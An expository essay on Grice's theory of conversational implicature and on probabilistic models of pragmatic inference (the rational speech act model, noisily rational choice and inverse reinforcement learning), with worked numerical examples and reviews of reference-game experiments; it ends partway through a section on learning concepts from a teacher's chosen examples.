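# Gricean pragmatics and machine learning from a human teacher's choices

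## How people infer what is left unsaid

Pragmatics is the study of how people mean more than their words mean. Its best-known theory comes from the British philosopher H. P. Grice (1913–1988). The central text is his *Logic and Conversation* (1975), which began as a lecture at Harvard in 1967. Grice held that listeners assume a speaker is cooperating with them, which lets them draw conclusions from what the speaker could have said but did not.

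Machine learning researchers have since applied the idea to machines that learn from people. A person teaching a machine may give it examples, demonstrations, instructions, praise or nothing at all, and in each case could have done something else. A machine that considers those alternatives can learn more from the same lesson, provided its model of how the person chooses is roughly right.

### What speakers say and what they implicate

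Grice's opening example concerns a man who has started work in a bank. Someone asks how he is getting on, and a mutual friend replies that he is doing quite well, likes his colleagues, and hasn't been to prison yet. The last remark literally means only that the man has not been to prison, but it suggests that he is the sort of person to give in to temptation (or perhaps that his colleagues are treacherous). Grice coined the word "implicature" for something a speaker conveys without saying it.

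Grice used "say" narrowly, to cover the conventional meaning of a speaker's words, the people and time they refer to, and the intended sense of any ambiguous phrase. For example, "He is in the grip of a vice" could mean that a man has a bad habit or that his sleeve is caught in a tool. Word meaning alone can also produce an implicature. "He is an Englishman; he is, therefore, brave" suggests, without saying, that bravery follows from being English. Grice called such implicatures conventional. His theory is about conversational implicatures, which hearers reach by assuming that the speaker is cooperating.

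The assumption has a name, the cooperative principle. It tells speakers to make whatever contribution the shared purpose of the conversation requires at that point. Under it Grice placed four groups of more specific rules, the maxims:

- Quantity: give as much information as the exchange requires, and no more.
- Quality: do not say what you believe to be false, or what you lack adequate evidence for.
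- Relation: be relevant.
- Manner: be clear, brief and orderly, and avoid obscurity and ambiguity.

Grice thought some maxims mattered more than others. He considered long-windedness a smaller fault than lying, and he doubted whether the rule against giving too much information was needed, since relevance might already cover it. He wanted to show that talking is one kind of purposeful, rational behaviour, and he gave each maxim a non-verbal counterpart. Someone who is helping to mend a car and is asked for four screws should hand over four, not two or six. A helper in the kitchen should not pass the salt when the cake needs sugar, or offer an oven cloth while the cook is still mixing.

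Implicatures arise when a hearer tries to reconcile a remark with these expectations. A driver says he is out of petrol, and a passer-by mentions a garage round the corner. Her remark would be irrelevant if she thought the garage was shut, so she implicates that it is, or may be, open. In a harder case, a man planning a holiday asks his companion where a friend lives, and she says only "Somewhere in the South of France." Her answer is less informative than he needs. If she is still cooperating, she probably does not know the town and will not guess, putting Quality before Quantity.

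The most famous example is a reference letter. A teacher writes on behalf of a pupil who has applied for a philosophy job, and mentions only the pupil's good English and regular attendance. Grice explains how the reader can infer the teacher's meaning by ruling out other explanations. The teacher chose to write, so he is willing to cooperate. The man is his pupil, so he is able to say more, and he knows that the reader wants more. He must therefore want to convey something he is reluctant to write down, which can only be that the pupil is no good at philosophy.

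A hearer may grasp an implicature intuitively, but it counts as conversational only if the hearer could also reach it by argument. Later writers call this condition calculability. The argument has a standard form: the speaker has said p; there is no reason to think she has stopped cooperating; she could not be cooperating unless she believed q; she knows the hearer can see this and has done nothing to stop the hearer from thinking q; so she has implicated q. The premises include the meaning of the words, the maxims, the context and background knowledge, and both parties must assume they share them.

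An implicature is also cancellable. Because it depends on an assumption about the speaker, she can withdraw it without contradicting herself. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Implicature*, a speaker says "Some athletes smoke" and then adds "Indeed, all do." The addition removes the suggestion that some athletes abstain, but the first sentence remains true. Context can also remove the suggestion, when it is obvious that the speaker doesn't know whether all athletes smoke. Grice had used this test before, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Grice*. J. L. Austin had claimed that a person correctly says "It looks to me as if I see something red" only when there is some reason for doubt. Grice answered that the speaker can immediately deny any doubt, so the doubt is not part of what the sentence means.

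### From "some" to "not all"

In logic, "some" means "at least one", which is compatible with "all". In English, it often seems to mean "not all" as well. Many philosophers had concluded that logical symbols and their English counterparts differ in meaning. Grice opened his lecture by calling this a common mistake that came from neglecting the conditions that govern conversation. He did not work through "some" in the lecture, but others did, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes a version by the linguist Yan Huang. The derivation runs as follows, with the hidden steps restored.

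1. The speaker said "Some athletes smoke."
2. She could have said "All athletes smoke", which is just as short, bears on the same topic, and is stronger: if all athletes smoke then some do, but not the other way round.
3. A cooperative speaker who believed the stronger statement would have made it, because Quantity calls for the information that the exchange requires.
4. So she does not believe that all athletes smoke.
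5. She knows whether all athletes smoke.
6. So she believes that not all of them do.
7. She has done nothing to stop the hearer from reaching this conclusion, and so she implicates it.

Step 5 is easy to overlook, but the argument stops at step 4 without it. From the maxims alone, the hearer can infer only that the speaker does not believe that all athletes smoke, or ¬B(all), where B means "the speaker believes". The implicature is the stronger claim that the speaker believes that some do not, or B(¬all). To reach it, the hearer must also make the knowledge assumption, which is that the speaker has a view on the matter, either B(all) or B(¬all).

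When the hearer can't assume that the speaker knows the relevant facts, a different implicature appears. If Fred asks Gina whether all athletes smoke and she replies that some do, he will normally conclude that she does not know about the rest. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats this as a problem for Grice's theory, since similar reasoning yields "not all" from one speaker and "I don't know" from another. The objection holds against Huang's version, which infers directly from the speaker's not making the stronger statement that she believes it is false. It has less force once the knowledge assumption is a premise, because the two results then come from different beliefs about the speaker. Grice's own explanations of his examples reflect this difference. The companion who helps to plan the holiday may well not know the town, so the hearer infers ignorance, whereas the teacher must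 know his pupil's work in philosophy, so the hearer infers that he has a bad opinion of it.

Step 2 contains the other assumption, that "all" was an alternative. An alternative is another word, example, action or signal that the person could have chosen. This assumption raises much greater difficulties than the first.

### Which alternatives count

A speaker who says "Some athletes smoke" could have made many stronger statements, such as that several athletes smoke, that some smoke regularly, or that 13% of them smoke. If not saying "all" implies "not all", then not saying "several" should imply "not several", but hardly anyone hears it that way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that the derivation of "not all" persuades people only because they already know what conclusion it should reach. This seems right as a criticism of the argument from Grice's maxims alone, because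 the maxims do not specify which unspoken sentences the hearer should compare with the spoken one.

In 1972, the linguist Laurence Horn supplied the missing list by proposing that certain words form scales, and that a weaker word on a scale brings the stronger one to mind. *Conceptual alternatives* (Buccola, Križ and Chemla, 2018) gives several pairs: "some" and "all", "or" and "and", "possible" and "certain", "allowed" and "required", "warm" and "hot". A person who calls the soup warm suggests that it is not hot. Given these scales, the derivation gives the right results, but the scales themselves need an explanation.

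"Some but not all athletes smoke" is also stronger than "Some athletes smoke". If a hearer uses it as the alternative, the same seven steps lead to the conclusion that the speaker thinks it is false. But if some athletes smoke and "some but not all" is false, then all of them smoke, which is the opposite of the observed implicature. The hearer cannot use both alternatives at once either. "Some" is true exactly when either "all" or "some but not all" is true, so rejecting both would mean rejecting what the speaker said. At most, the hearer could conclude that the speaker does not know which of them is true. Linguists call this the symmetry problem and trace it to Anthony Kroch's 1972 work.

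Real listeners show no such symmetry. Schwarz and Wagner (2024), in *Symmetry resolution and blocking*, test this with natural replies. If someone reports that some players responded, a second person can sensibly object, "No, all of them did!" but not "No, not all of them did!", because nobody understood the report to mean that all of them did.

The obvious difference between the two alternatives is length. "All" is one word, like "some", and "some but not all" is four. A crude rule would therefore let the hearer only swap one word for another. Buccola and colleagues say this rule also explains a difference between English and Japanese. English speakers who mention someone's "brother" suggest nothing about which of the two is older. Because Japanese has single words for an older brother (*ani*) and a younger one (*otooto*), a speaker who uses the general word *kyoodai* suggests that she does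 not know which applies.

In 2007, Roni Katzir turned the idea into a theory of sentence structure, in which a sentence's alternatives are the structures at most as complex as the sentence itself. Linglib's *Structurally-Defined Alternatives*, part of the documentation of a software library for linguistic theory, lists the three operations that produce them: deleting a part, contracting the structure, and substituting one item for another. Substitution turns "some" into "all". Unless the phrase "some but not all" is already available in the context, no sequence of these operations can produce it from "some", so the troublesome alternative never enters the comparison. Danny Fox and Katzir argued in *On the characterization of alternatives* (2011) that context could not have excluded it instead, because context can narrow a set of alternatives but cannot keep one of a symmetric pair and drop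 the other.

Romoli, Breheny and colleagues, in *The symmetry problem* (2018), call the structural approach the most developed attempt at a solution, but they add to the evidence against it. In one counterexample, about playing cards, "Some of Mary's cards are red" can suggest that not all of them are. But "black" is no more complex than "red", so under the structural approach "Some of Mary's cards are black" should be an alternative too. A hearer who rejected that alternative would conclude that all of Mary's cards are red, which nobody does. Swanson, in *Structurally Defined Alternatives and Lexicalizations of XOR*, goes further and doubts that any single factor determines which alternatives matter.

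Two recent proposals try to solve these problems. Schwarz and Wagner restrict the meanings a hearer can infer rather than the alternatives the hearer can consider. A hearer may not strengthen a sentence into a meaning that another sentence, no more complex, already states literally. "Some players responded" cannot come to mean that all did, because "All players responded" says that and is no more complex. It can mean that some but not all did, because stating that in full takes more words. The same rule solves the problem of Mary's cards. Schwarz and Wagner also find implicatures that Katzir's filter would rule out. Where every detail matters, a report that the detective concluded that Jed stole some of the books can suggest that the detective did not conclude that Jed left some behind, even though the unspoken alternative contains an extra negation. The evidence consists largely of judgements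 about which replies sound natural, and some of the examples need a lot of context to work. The journal version, *Resolving symmetry without constraining alternatives* (Schwarz and Wagner, 2026), also disputes the claim that context cannot break the symmetry.

Buccola and colleagues look for the answer in concepts rather than words. It is odd to say that John broke all of his arms, because "both" would have been the better word. French speakers find the equivalent sentence just as odd, although French has no ordinary single word for "both". It seems, then, that hearers can compare a sentence with an alternative their language has no word for. Buccola and colleagues propose that alternatives arise when a hearer replaces one basic concept with another, and that "all" is basic but "some but not all" is not. This would also explain why many languages have a word for "all" but none for "some but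 not all".

The dispute is unresolved, but it has already shown that listeners need a set of alternatives before they can infer what a speaker left unsaid. With the wrong set, a listener can reason correctly and still conclude the opposite of what the speaker meant. This finding also matters outside linguistics.

### Rival accounts

Dan Sperber and Deirdre Wilson's relevance theory replaces all the maxims with a single principle of relevance. An utterance is more relevant the more it improves the hearer's knowledge and the less effort it takes to process. In their example, a doctor can truthfully tell a patient "You are ill", "You have the flu", or "You have the flu or 29 is the square root of 843". The second is the most relevant because it is more informative than the first and easier to process than the third. On this account, hearers try the easiest interpretations first and stop at the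 first one relevant enough to be worth the effort. They take "some" to mean "some but not all" when "at least some" would tell them too little.

Relevance theory has the merit of describing what a hearer might do in the second or so available. Its weakness is that it is hard to say in advance which interpretation the theory predicts, because a single remark has infinitely many consequences in a given context and there is no unit for processing effort. Critics have accused relevance theorists of explaining each case after the fact, which is the same charge relevance theorists bring against Grice.

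Other linguists, including Gennaro Chierchia, attribute the inference from "some" to "not all" to grammar. They hold that a sentence can contain a silent operator, close in meaning to "only", which adds the denial of certain alternatives to the sentence's literal meaning. The operator can apply to just part of a sentence, so it can explain readings that are hard to derive by reasoning about the whole utterance. For example, "The boy did not eat some of the cookies, he ate all the cookies" is a contradiction on the ordinary meaning of "some", yet people understand it as denying that he ate some but not all of them. An operator below the negation gives that reading. Followers of Grice reply that the sentence needs a special intonation, and Horn has explained the reading as an implicature in its own right.

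The grammatical account also faces the problem of alternatives, since its operator needs a set of propositions to deny. Schwarz and Wagner say that their arguments hold whichever account is right. The grammatical account covers less than Grice's, however. If grammar produces "not all", that explains something about sentences but nothing about the helper with the screws. Grice's account covers both because its premises concern a person with a purpose and several ways to pursue it. The probability models of language that machine learning has borrowed, especially the rational speech act model, start from the same premises.

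A more awkward objection to that programme is that people often do not cooperate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a defendant who, when asked whether he was in the bank on the day of the robbery, replies that he took his mother to the hospital that day. He implicates that he was elsewhere, and he may be trying to mislead the court. Even friendly speakers withhold bad news out of politeness and exaggerate to please. A hearer who treats every omission as informative will sometimes misread them, so cooperation is best seen as one more assumption about the speaker that may be false.

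### Choices as evidence

To use this reasoning in a machine, its designers have to replace "she would have said so" with a number. The standard tool is Bayes' rule, which describes how evidence should change a belief. The prior P(h) is the probability of a hypothesis h before the evidence arrives. The likelihood P(d | h) is the probability of seeing the evidence d if h is true. The posterior P(h | d) is the probability of h once the evidence is in:

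P(h | d) = P(d | h) × P(h) / Σ P(d | h′) × P(h′)

The sum in the denominator runs over all the hypotheses under consideration and makes the posteriors add up to one.

Grice's reference letter can illustrate Bayes' rule with some invented figures. Suppose a hiring committee thinks a candidate is equally likely to be good or bad at philosophy. A teacher would leave philosophy out of the letter 2% of the time for a good pupil and 60% of the time for a bad one. If the teacher leaves it out, the posterior probability that the candidate is bad is 0.6 × 0.5 / (0.6 × 0.5 + 0.02 × 0.5), or about 97%. Now suppose the teacher only ever taught him English. She would omit philosophy just as often whether he was good or bad at it, so the two likelihoods are equal and the probability stays at 50%. The assumption that the teacher knows how good he is at philosophy therefore enters the calculation as a difference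 between the two likelihoods.

Where do the likelihoods come from? For actions in general, researchers usually begin with a reward function, a rule that scores states or actions and stands for what the person wants. A perfectly rational person would always take the option with the highest score. Real people slip, get distracted and change their minds, so the usual model is noisily rational choice, in which the probability of an option grows exponentially with its value:

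P(a) = exp(β × R(a)) / Σ exp(β × R(a′))

Here R(a) is the reward for option a, the sum runs over every option the person had, and the parameter β sets how reliably she picks the best one. (Other names for the model are Boltzmann rationality and softmax choice.)

A woman at a counter can choose tea, which is worth 2 to her, or coffee, which is worth 1. With β = 1, she chooses tea with probability e² / (e² + e¹), or about 73%. With β = 3, the probability is about 95%, and with β = 0 it is 50%. Only the difference between the two values matters, so adding 100 to both would not change these probabilities.

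A machine that watches her has to infer those values from her choices. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the designer supplies a reward function and the machine searches for behaviour that scores well on it. In inverse reinforcement learning, the machine observes behaviour and infers a reward function that would explain it. Suppose there are two hypotheses, that she values tea one point above coffee or coffee one point above tea, and the machine treats them as equally likely at first. If β = 1 and she takes tea, the posterior for the tea hypothesis is 73%. If she takes tea on three separate days, the odds rise to e³, about 20 to 1, and the posterior reaches 95%. The calculation has the same form for a task with many steps, except that the value of an action includes the rewards the person can expect to collect afterwards.

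Behaviour never fully determines the reward function. Doubling every reward and halving β leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so a person with a mild preference who chooses carefully looks exactly like one with a strong preference who chooses carelessly. The problem is worse if the model allows for no mistakes, because a reward of zero for everything makes every possible action optimal and so fits any behaviour. The alternatives matter here as much as they did for "some". If the coffee had run out, the woman would have taken tea under either hypothesis. The likelihood is 1 in both cases, so her choice gives no evidence about her taste. A machine without the information that the pot was empty will still infer a preference, which she may not have.

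A choice is informative to the degree that the chooser would have chosen differently if the facts had been different. In Bayes' rule, that degree is the likelihood ratio, which was 30 to 1 for the letter from a teacher who knew his pupil's philosophy, about 2.7 to 1 for one cup of tea, and 1 to 1 when there was no coffee. The same calculation applies when the choice is not a choice of words, and when the chooser is not communicating.

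It matters whether the woman at the counter is trying to teach. So far she has only wanted a drink. Suppose she now knows that a machine is watching to learn what to serve her in future. Before she takes the tea, she pushes the coffee to the far end of the counter. The push takes a little effort and doesn't get her a better drink. Someone who only wanted a drink would hardly ever do it, whichever drink she preferred, so a machine that assumes this is all she wants can learn almost nothing from it. Someone who wanted the machine to reach the right conclusion might well do it if she preferred tea, but would have no reason to if she preferred coffee. A machine that knows it is being taught may therefore learn more from the push than from her taking the tea.

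## A probability model of a speaker's choice of words

The rational speech act model (RSA) treats choosing a word like any other noisy choice, in which a person is more likely to choose an option the more valuable it is. A word's value depends on how well it informs the listener. Frank and Goodman (2012) introduced the model in *Predicting Pragmatic Reasoning in Language Games*, using a game in which a speaker and a listener look at the same few objects. The speaker says one word, and the listener bets on which object the speaker means.

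### A game with three objects

Suppose a speaker wants to refer to a blue square, a blue circle or a green square, and the only words available are "blue", "green", "square" and "circle". She says "blue". That describes two of the objects, but she would probably have said "circle" if she had meant the blue circle, so she more likely means the blue square. The Rational Speech Acts (RSA) model uses three equations to calculate how much more likely this is.

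They start from an imaginary literal listener, who knows what the words mean but gives no thought to why the speaker chose them. This listener divides the probability equally among the objects that fit:

L0(o | w) = 1/n(w) if word w is true of object o, and 0 otherwise

Here n(w) is the number of objects that w is true of. After hearing "blue", the literal listener assigns probability 1/2 each to the blue square and the blue circle. After hearing "circle", the listener assigns probability 1 to the blue circle.

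The speaker has an object in mind and wants the literal listener to pick it. She prefers words that make the right guess likely and take little effort to say:

S1(w | o) ∝ exp(β × [ln L0(o | w) − cost(w)])

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". Dividing each result by the sum of the results for all the words gives probabilities. This is the formula for noisily rational choice with the reward filled in (linguists usually write α for β). The logarithm of 1 is 0 and that of 1/2 is about −0.69. The logarithm falls without limit as the probability approaches 0, so the speaker never uses a word that is false of her object.

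The pragmatic listener then applies Bayes' rule to this speaker:

L1(o | w) ∝ S1(w | o) × P(o)

P(o) is the prior probability that the speaker would want to mention o at all.

If β = 1 and all words cost nothing, the exponential and the logarithm cancel out. The speaker then matches probabilities, which means that she chooses each word in proportion to the literal listener's chance of guessing right. For the blue circle, "blue" scores 1/2 and "circle" scores 1, so she says "blue" a third of the time. For the blue square, "blue" and "square" both score 1/2, so she says each half the time. The full set of probabilities is:

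| Object she means | "blue" | "green" | "square" | "circle" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue square | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Blue circle | 1/3 | 0 | 0 | 2/3 |
| Green square | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 |

A listener who hears "blue" needs only the first column. If all three objects were equally likely beforehand, the probability of the blue square is (1/2) / (1/2 + 1/3) = 3/5, and the probability of the blue circle is 2/5.

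The preference is modest because this speaker is rather careless. She says "blue" for the circle one time in three, although an unambiguous word is available. The same word is more informative when it comes from a more careful speaker. The speaker says "blue" for the circle with probability 1/(1 + 2^β), so the listener's confidence in the blue square rises from 60% at β = 1 to 71% at β = 2, and approaches 100% as β grows. The prior also matters. If people mention the circle twice as often as the blue square, the comparison at β = 1 becomes 1/2 × 1 for the blue square against 1/3 × 2 for the circle, so the circle is more likely, with probability 4/7.

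Changing the vocabulary can also reverse the answer. Without the word "circle", a speaker who means the blue circle has to say "blue", while one who means the blue square can still say "square", so the listener should favour the circle by 2 to 1. If "square" is missing instead, "blue" is the only word for the blue square, and the probability that the speaker means the square rises to 3/4. Removing "green" makes no difference to someone who hears "blue", since neither blue object could have been called green.

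Adding the phrase "blue square" has the least welcome effect, because it can make the circle the more likely meaning of "blue". If the phrase costs no more than a single word, a speaker who means the blue square uses it half the time and says "blue" only a quarter of the time, so a listener who hears "blue" gives the circle a probability of 4/7. This is related to the symmetry problem, and the cost term can fix it. The blue square becomes more likely again once the longer phrase costs more than about 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2), but this depends on the modeller choosing a suitable cost.

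### How well it predicted people's bets

Frank and Goodman recruited 745 people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Each person saw one set of three objects, which varied in two respects, such as colour and shape, and bet by dividing 100 points among the possible answers. Of these people, 206 bet on which word a speaker would use for a marked object. Another 263 were told which word the speaker had used and bet on which object the speaker meant. The remaining 276 also bet on the object, but were told only that the speaker had used a word they did not know. Frank and Goodman used this last group's bets as the prior, a measure of which objects people expected a speaker to mention.

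The researchers set β to 1 and gave every word the same cost, so they did not tune the model to fit the listeners' answers. The model's predictions correlated with people's average bets at 0.98 for speakers and 0.99 for listeners. The priors alone correlated with the listeners' bets at only 0.19. Without the cases where the model predicted 0 or 100, which include every case where the word fitted only one object, the correlation for listeners was still 0.87.

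These numbers helped make the model famous, but they are weaker evidence about reasoning than they seem. Sikos, Venhuizen and colleagues re-examined the displays in *Reevaluating pragmatic reasoning in language games* (2021). In about a third of them, the word fitted only one object, so a listener just needed to know what it meant. In another 40%, reasoning could not have determined which object the speaker meant. Only about 17% were like the blue square and blue circle, where thinking about the speaker should favour one object, and just 24 listeners had seen that particular arrangement.

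Sikos and colleagues then ran three new experiments and compared RSA with a literal-listener model that used the same measured priors. RSA fitted the data no better. Speakers chose informative words, but listeners seldom took that into account. This is a serious challenge to the 2012 experiment, although the participants were strangers answering a single question on a website and had little reason to think hard about an imaginary speaker. A better test would change something that matters only to a listener who is thinking about the speaker.

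### A speaker who has seen only part of the facts

What the speaker knows is a good candidate. Grice's route from "some" to "not all" requires the speaker to know whether "all" is true, and Goodman and Stuhlmüller (2013), in *Knowledge and Implicature*, built this requirement into the model. Their speaker may be unsure of the facts, so she scores each word by its average value over the situations she thinks possible:

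S1(w | observation) ∝ exp(β × E[ln L0(s | w)])

Here s is the true state of the world, and E is the average over the speaker's beliefs. If she thinks there is any chance that "all" is false, the average includes the logarithm of zero, so she cannot say "all".

In one of the stories, Laura receives three letters of a type that almost always contains checks. She says on the phone how many she has looked at, and that "some of the letters have checks inside". If she has looked at all three, she could have said "all" had it been true, so her "some" is strong evidence that at least one letter has no check. If she has looked at only two and found checks in both, she cannot say "all", because the third may be empty. In that case, her "some" is no evidence that any letter lacks a check.

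The model fit the data best with β = 3.4 and a 62% chance that any one letter contained a check. With those values, if all three letters had checks, a speaker who had looked at all of them would say "some" only about 2% of the time. A listener who hears "some" from her should give "all three" a probability below 1%. That probability rises to about 28% if she has looked at only two letters, and to about 38% if she has looked at only one.

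Fifty people read such stories and bet on how many objects had the property. When the speaker had looked at every object, they bet much less on three than on two. When she had looked at only one or two, the difference disappeared. Before analyzing the bets, Goodman and Stuhlmüller excluded trials where participants did not believe the set-up. For example, some people thought Laura knew the whole answer even though she had opened only one letter, which was reasonable because she receives such letters regularly.

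A second experiment, with another 50 people, tested number words. A common though disputed view is that "one" literally means "at least one", and that "exactly one" is an implicature. Suppose Laura has looked at two of three letters and says that one has a check. She would have said "two" if both had, so the total can't be three, but the unopened letter could bring it to two. People bet accordingly, more on one than on three but no more on one than on two.

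Across both experiments, the correlation between the model's bets and participants' average bets was 0.96, or 0.95 when all trials were included and the model accounted for what each participant thought the speaker knew. This is better evidence than the 2012 fit, because a literal listener would not infer "not all" from "some" at all, let alone only when the speaker is well informed. Goodman and Stuhlmüller grant that a theory on which grammar produces "not all" could let a speaker's ignorance block the implicature, but they argue that it would need further mechanisms to explain the partial inference from "one".

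### Maximising instead of choosing noisily

Game theorists had already built a similar model without the noise. *Quantity implicatures, exhaustive interpretation, and rational conversation* (Franke, 2011) sets out the iterated best response model, in which each player always makes the best choice given a belief about how sophisticated the other player is. Players at level 0 simply use or interpret words truthfully. Players at each higher level respond as well as they can to players one level below, and the process continues until further steps change nothing.

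In the game with the three objects, a speaker who chooses the best word for a literal listener always says "circle" for the blue circle. A listener who expects this is certain that "blue" means the blue square. RSA gives the same answer if β is infinite. With β = 1, it gives the blue square a probability of only 60%, because the speaker might have said "blue" for the blue circle even though "circle" would have been clearer.

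The extra levels allow inferences that are hard to get in one step. "You may take an apple or a pear" normally means that either is allowed, although in standard logic it means only that at least one is. In Franke's model, a speaker who could offer only apples would say "You may take an apple", and one who could offer only pears would say "You may take a pear", which leaves "an apple or a pear" for the speaker who allows either. The same argument would wrongly make "Martha is in love with Alf or Bert" mean that she loves both. Franke calls this a curious result, and avoiding it requires a richer description of what the speaker may know. In *RSA vs IBR*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz rebuilt Franke's explanation of the fruit example as an RSA model and found neither the original nor the RSA version convincing.

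Degen and Franke, in *Optimal Reasoning About Referential Expressions* (2012), tested how many steps of reasoning people take. Participants saw robots and monsters in hats or scarves and received a picture as a message, supposedly from an earlier player. In the simple version, a picture of a red hat could mean a robot or a green monster, but the sender also had a picture for the monster and none for the robot. This is the earlier game without the word "square". Players who reasoned about the sender should always have chosen the robot, and participants chose it 79% of the time. In a harder version, where two of the available pictures also fitted the target, participants chose the target 54% of the time.

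RSA with β = 1 would give 75% and 60%, which is much closer than predicting certainty. But a second group played the sender, and when the object had one picture that was unique to it and another that it shared, they sent the unique one 95% of the time, whereas RSA with β = 1 predicts 67%. Raising β to about 4.2 would match the senders, but then a listener who understood them would also pick the robot 95% of the time, so no single value fits both groups. Listeners seem to underestimate how careful speakers are, as Sikos and colleagues also found.

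### What the model keeps of Grice

In *The Rational Speech Act Framework*, Degen (2023) matches the parts of the model to the maxims. Starting from literal meaning excludes false statements, as Quality does. The reward for informing the listener corresponds to Quantity and, to some extent, Relation, while the penalty for using a word covers the part of Manner that concerns brevity. The model contains no maxims of its own. Its speaker pursues one goal as well as she can, which is close to Grice's hope of showing that talk is a kind of rational behaviour. The linguist Potts (2021) counts the absence of maxims as a benefit, since he considers Grice's account inspiring but not precise enough.

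The model treats an implicature as a matter of degree rather than as either present or absent. In Degen's example, there are four cookies and a speaker says "Alex ate some of the cookies." If every number from zero to four was equally likely beforehand, a literal listener would give "all four" a probability of 25%, and a pragmatic listener with β = 1 would give it about 6%. If the pragmatic listener had been 80% sure that Alex would eat all four, with the rest spread evenly, the probability would be about 52%. The same words can therefore leave a listener nearly certain that Alex didn't eat them all, or undecided, depending on what the listener expected. This seems more realistic than a rule that "some" always implies "not all".

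The basic RSA model also leaves out the speaker's intention that the hearer should infer what she implies. In Grice's account, the speaker knows that the hearer can work out what she is implying, and lets him do it. The speaker in the basic RSA model expects a literal listener, who won't work out anything implied. When she says "blue" for the blue square, she isn't relying on anyone to notice that she avoided "circle". A pragmatic listener reaches the right conclusion anyway, much as one can learn a woman's taste in drinks by watching what she chooses. Adding another level, with a speaker who plans for a pragmatic listener, would restore some of this intention.

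### Objections to RSA as a theory of people

One objection is that the model has too many adjustable parts. The modeller can choose β, the costs, the priors, the set of possible meanings and the number of levels, and changing β alone from 1 to 3.4 raises the probability of the blue square from 60% to 85%. More elaborate versions have more parts. Goodman and Frank's *Pragmatic Language Interpretation as Probabilistic Inference* reviews models that explain exaggeration, irony and metaphor by having the listener infer the speaker's goals as well as her meaning. Degen answers that RSA is both a theory under constant revision and a tool for stating rival hypotheses precisely enough to test. That is a fair defence of a model whose parts the researchers have measured or fixed in advance, as Frank and Goodman did. But we learn little about the framework as a whole from one good fit, and researchers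 should compare each model with a simpler one.

Specifying the alternatives is a deeper difficulty, since removing one word reversed the answer in the three-object game. Franke says that his model is a theory of reasoning about alternatives and does not explain where they come from. Goodman and Stuhlmüller likewise take "none", "some" and "all" as given, and say that a grammatical rule could supply them. Researchers can show people the options in an experiment, but people in ordinary conversation have no such list. Degen and Franke showed their participants the options, and suggest this as one reason why they did slightly better than chance on the harder inference when participants in an earlier study had not.

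Real speakers also use more words than the model predicts. They often add a word that the listener doesn't need, such as a colour when only one object of that shape is present. If every word is either true or false of an object, the extra word adds no information and only makes the description longer. *When redundancy is useful* (2019) accounts for the extra words by letting words fit objects to different degrees. A second word can then make a description more reliable even if the first should have been enough.

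A further criticism is that a model can predict a group's average well without describing anyone in the group. In Degen and Franke's simple version, 11 of about 30 listeners chose the robot all six times and 3 chose it exactly half the time, with most of the others in between. In the harder version, only one person was right every time. Franke and Degen (2016), in *Reasoning in Reference Games*, examined such differences with models that allow for several types of player, from literal to sophisticated. Summarizing this work, Franke (2015) reported that a model in which everyone reasons alike predicted individuals' behavior over repeated games very poorly. The mixed model includes RSA as a special case, so this finding corrects RSA more than it refutes it.

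The differences between people also seem to reflect ability more than chance. Mayn found in a doctoral dissertation that performance in these games depended on logical reasoning and the ability to think about other people's mental states, but not on working memory capacity. In Goodman and Stuhlmüller's data, the correlation of 0.95 for average bets falls to a median of 0.75 for individual participants, even after allowing for each person's beliefs.

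### The same inference without words

In the three equations, w can also stand for a nonverbal action, such as pointing. Bohn and Frank, in *Pragmatics as Social Inference About Intentional Action* (2025), tested whether people reason about looking and pointing as they do about words, in six online experiments with 231 adults. A cartoon animal stood between two tables. One table held an unfamiliar toy, and the other held an identical toy and a different one. The animal turned to the table with two toys. It either asked for something by a made-up name, or it just looked or pointed and a caption asked the participant to hand over the toy it wanted.

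If the animal had wanted the toy that was on both tables, it could have turned to the table where that toy stood alone. Participants therefore chose the other toy 77% to 81% of the time, whether the animal spoke, pointed or only looked. A second experiment, in which each person saw only one kind of request, gave almost the same figures. Bohn and Frank did not fit RSA to these choices, but with β = 1 it predicts that the listener will choose the other toy 75% of the time, because an animal that wants the toy on both tables turns to the fuller table a third of the time, and one that wants the other toy always does.

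The inference disappeared when the animal could not have known about the alternative. People chose the other toy 51% of the time when a barrier hid the table with the single toy, and 45% of the time when the single toy appeared only after the request. Both rates are close to guessing, as the model predicts when every speaker has to use the same signal. In the ordinary version, people chose the other toy only 67% of the time in this experiment, and Bohn and Frank attribute this low figure to chance.

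Other experiments varied whether the animal meant to turn. When it turned because another animal had greeted it, participants chose the other toy 64% of the time, against 75% in the ordinary version. When it turned because a bell rang, they did so 59% of the time, against 74%. Neither difference was reliable. In the last experiment, a tornado picked the animal up, spun it round and dropped it facing the table with two toys. Participants then chose the other toy 53% of the time, against 80% in the ordinary version, a clear difference. The animal faced the same table and made the same request in both versions, but participants treated the direction it faced as evidence only if the animal had chosen it. The experiments tested one kind of inference in English-speaking adults with US internet addresses, so they don't show how widely people reason this way.

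## Learning a concept from examples a teacher has chosen

The animal in Bohn and Frank's experiments wanted one particular toy. A teacher usually wants to convey something more general, such as a rule or a category, and often uses examples to do so. What a learner can conclude from an example depends on how the teacher selected it.

### Where an example comes from

Suppose a rule is either "even numbers" or "multiples of four", and a learner thinks the two equally likely. The only possible examples are 2 and 4. The learner sees a 4 and hears that it fits the rule. Although 4 fits both rules, it may still help the learner tell them apart, depending on which of three assumptions the learner makes.

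Under weak sampling, someone picks a number at random and then says whether it fits. The number 4 would come up half the time under either rule, so the learner's belief in "multiples of four" stays at 50%. (A 2 would have settled the matter, since it fits only one of the rules.)

Under strong sampling, someone draws at random from the numbers that fit the rule. They would always draw 4 if the rule were "multiples of four", but only half the time if it were "even numbers", so the learner's belief in "multiples of four" rises to 2/3. In general, each member of a concept with n members has a 1/n chance of being drawn, so an example that fits two concepts favours the smaller one. Between 1 and 100 there are 50 even numbers and 25 multiples of four, so one multiple of four favours the narrower rule by 2 to 1, and three drawn independently favour it by 8 to 1. People seem to treat new words this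 way. In experiments by Xu and Tenenbaum, participants applied a new word more narrowly after three examples than after one.

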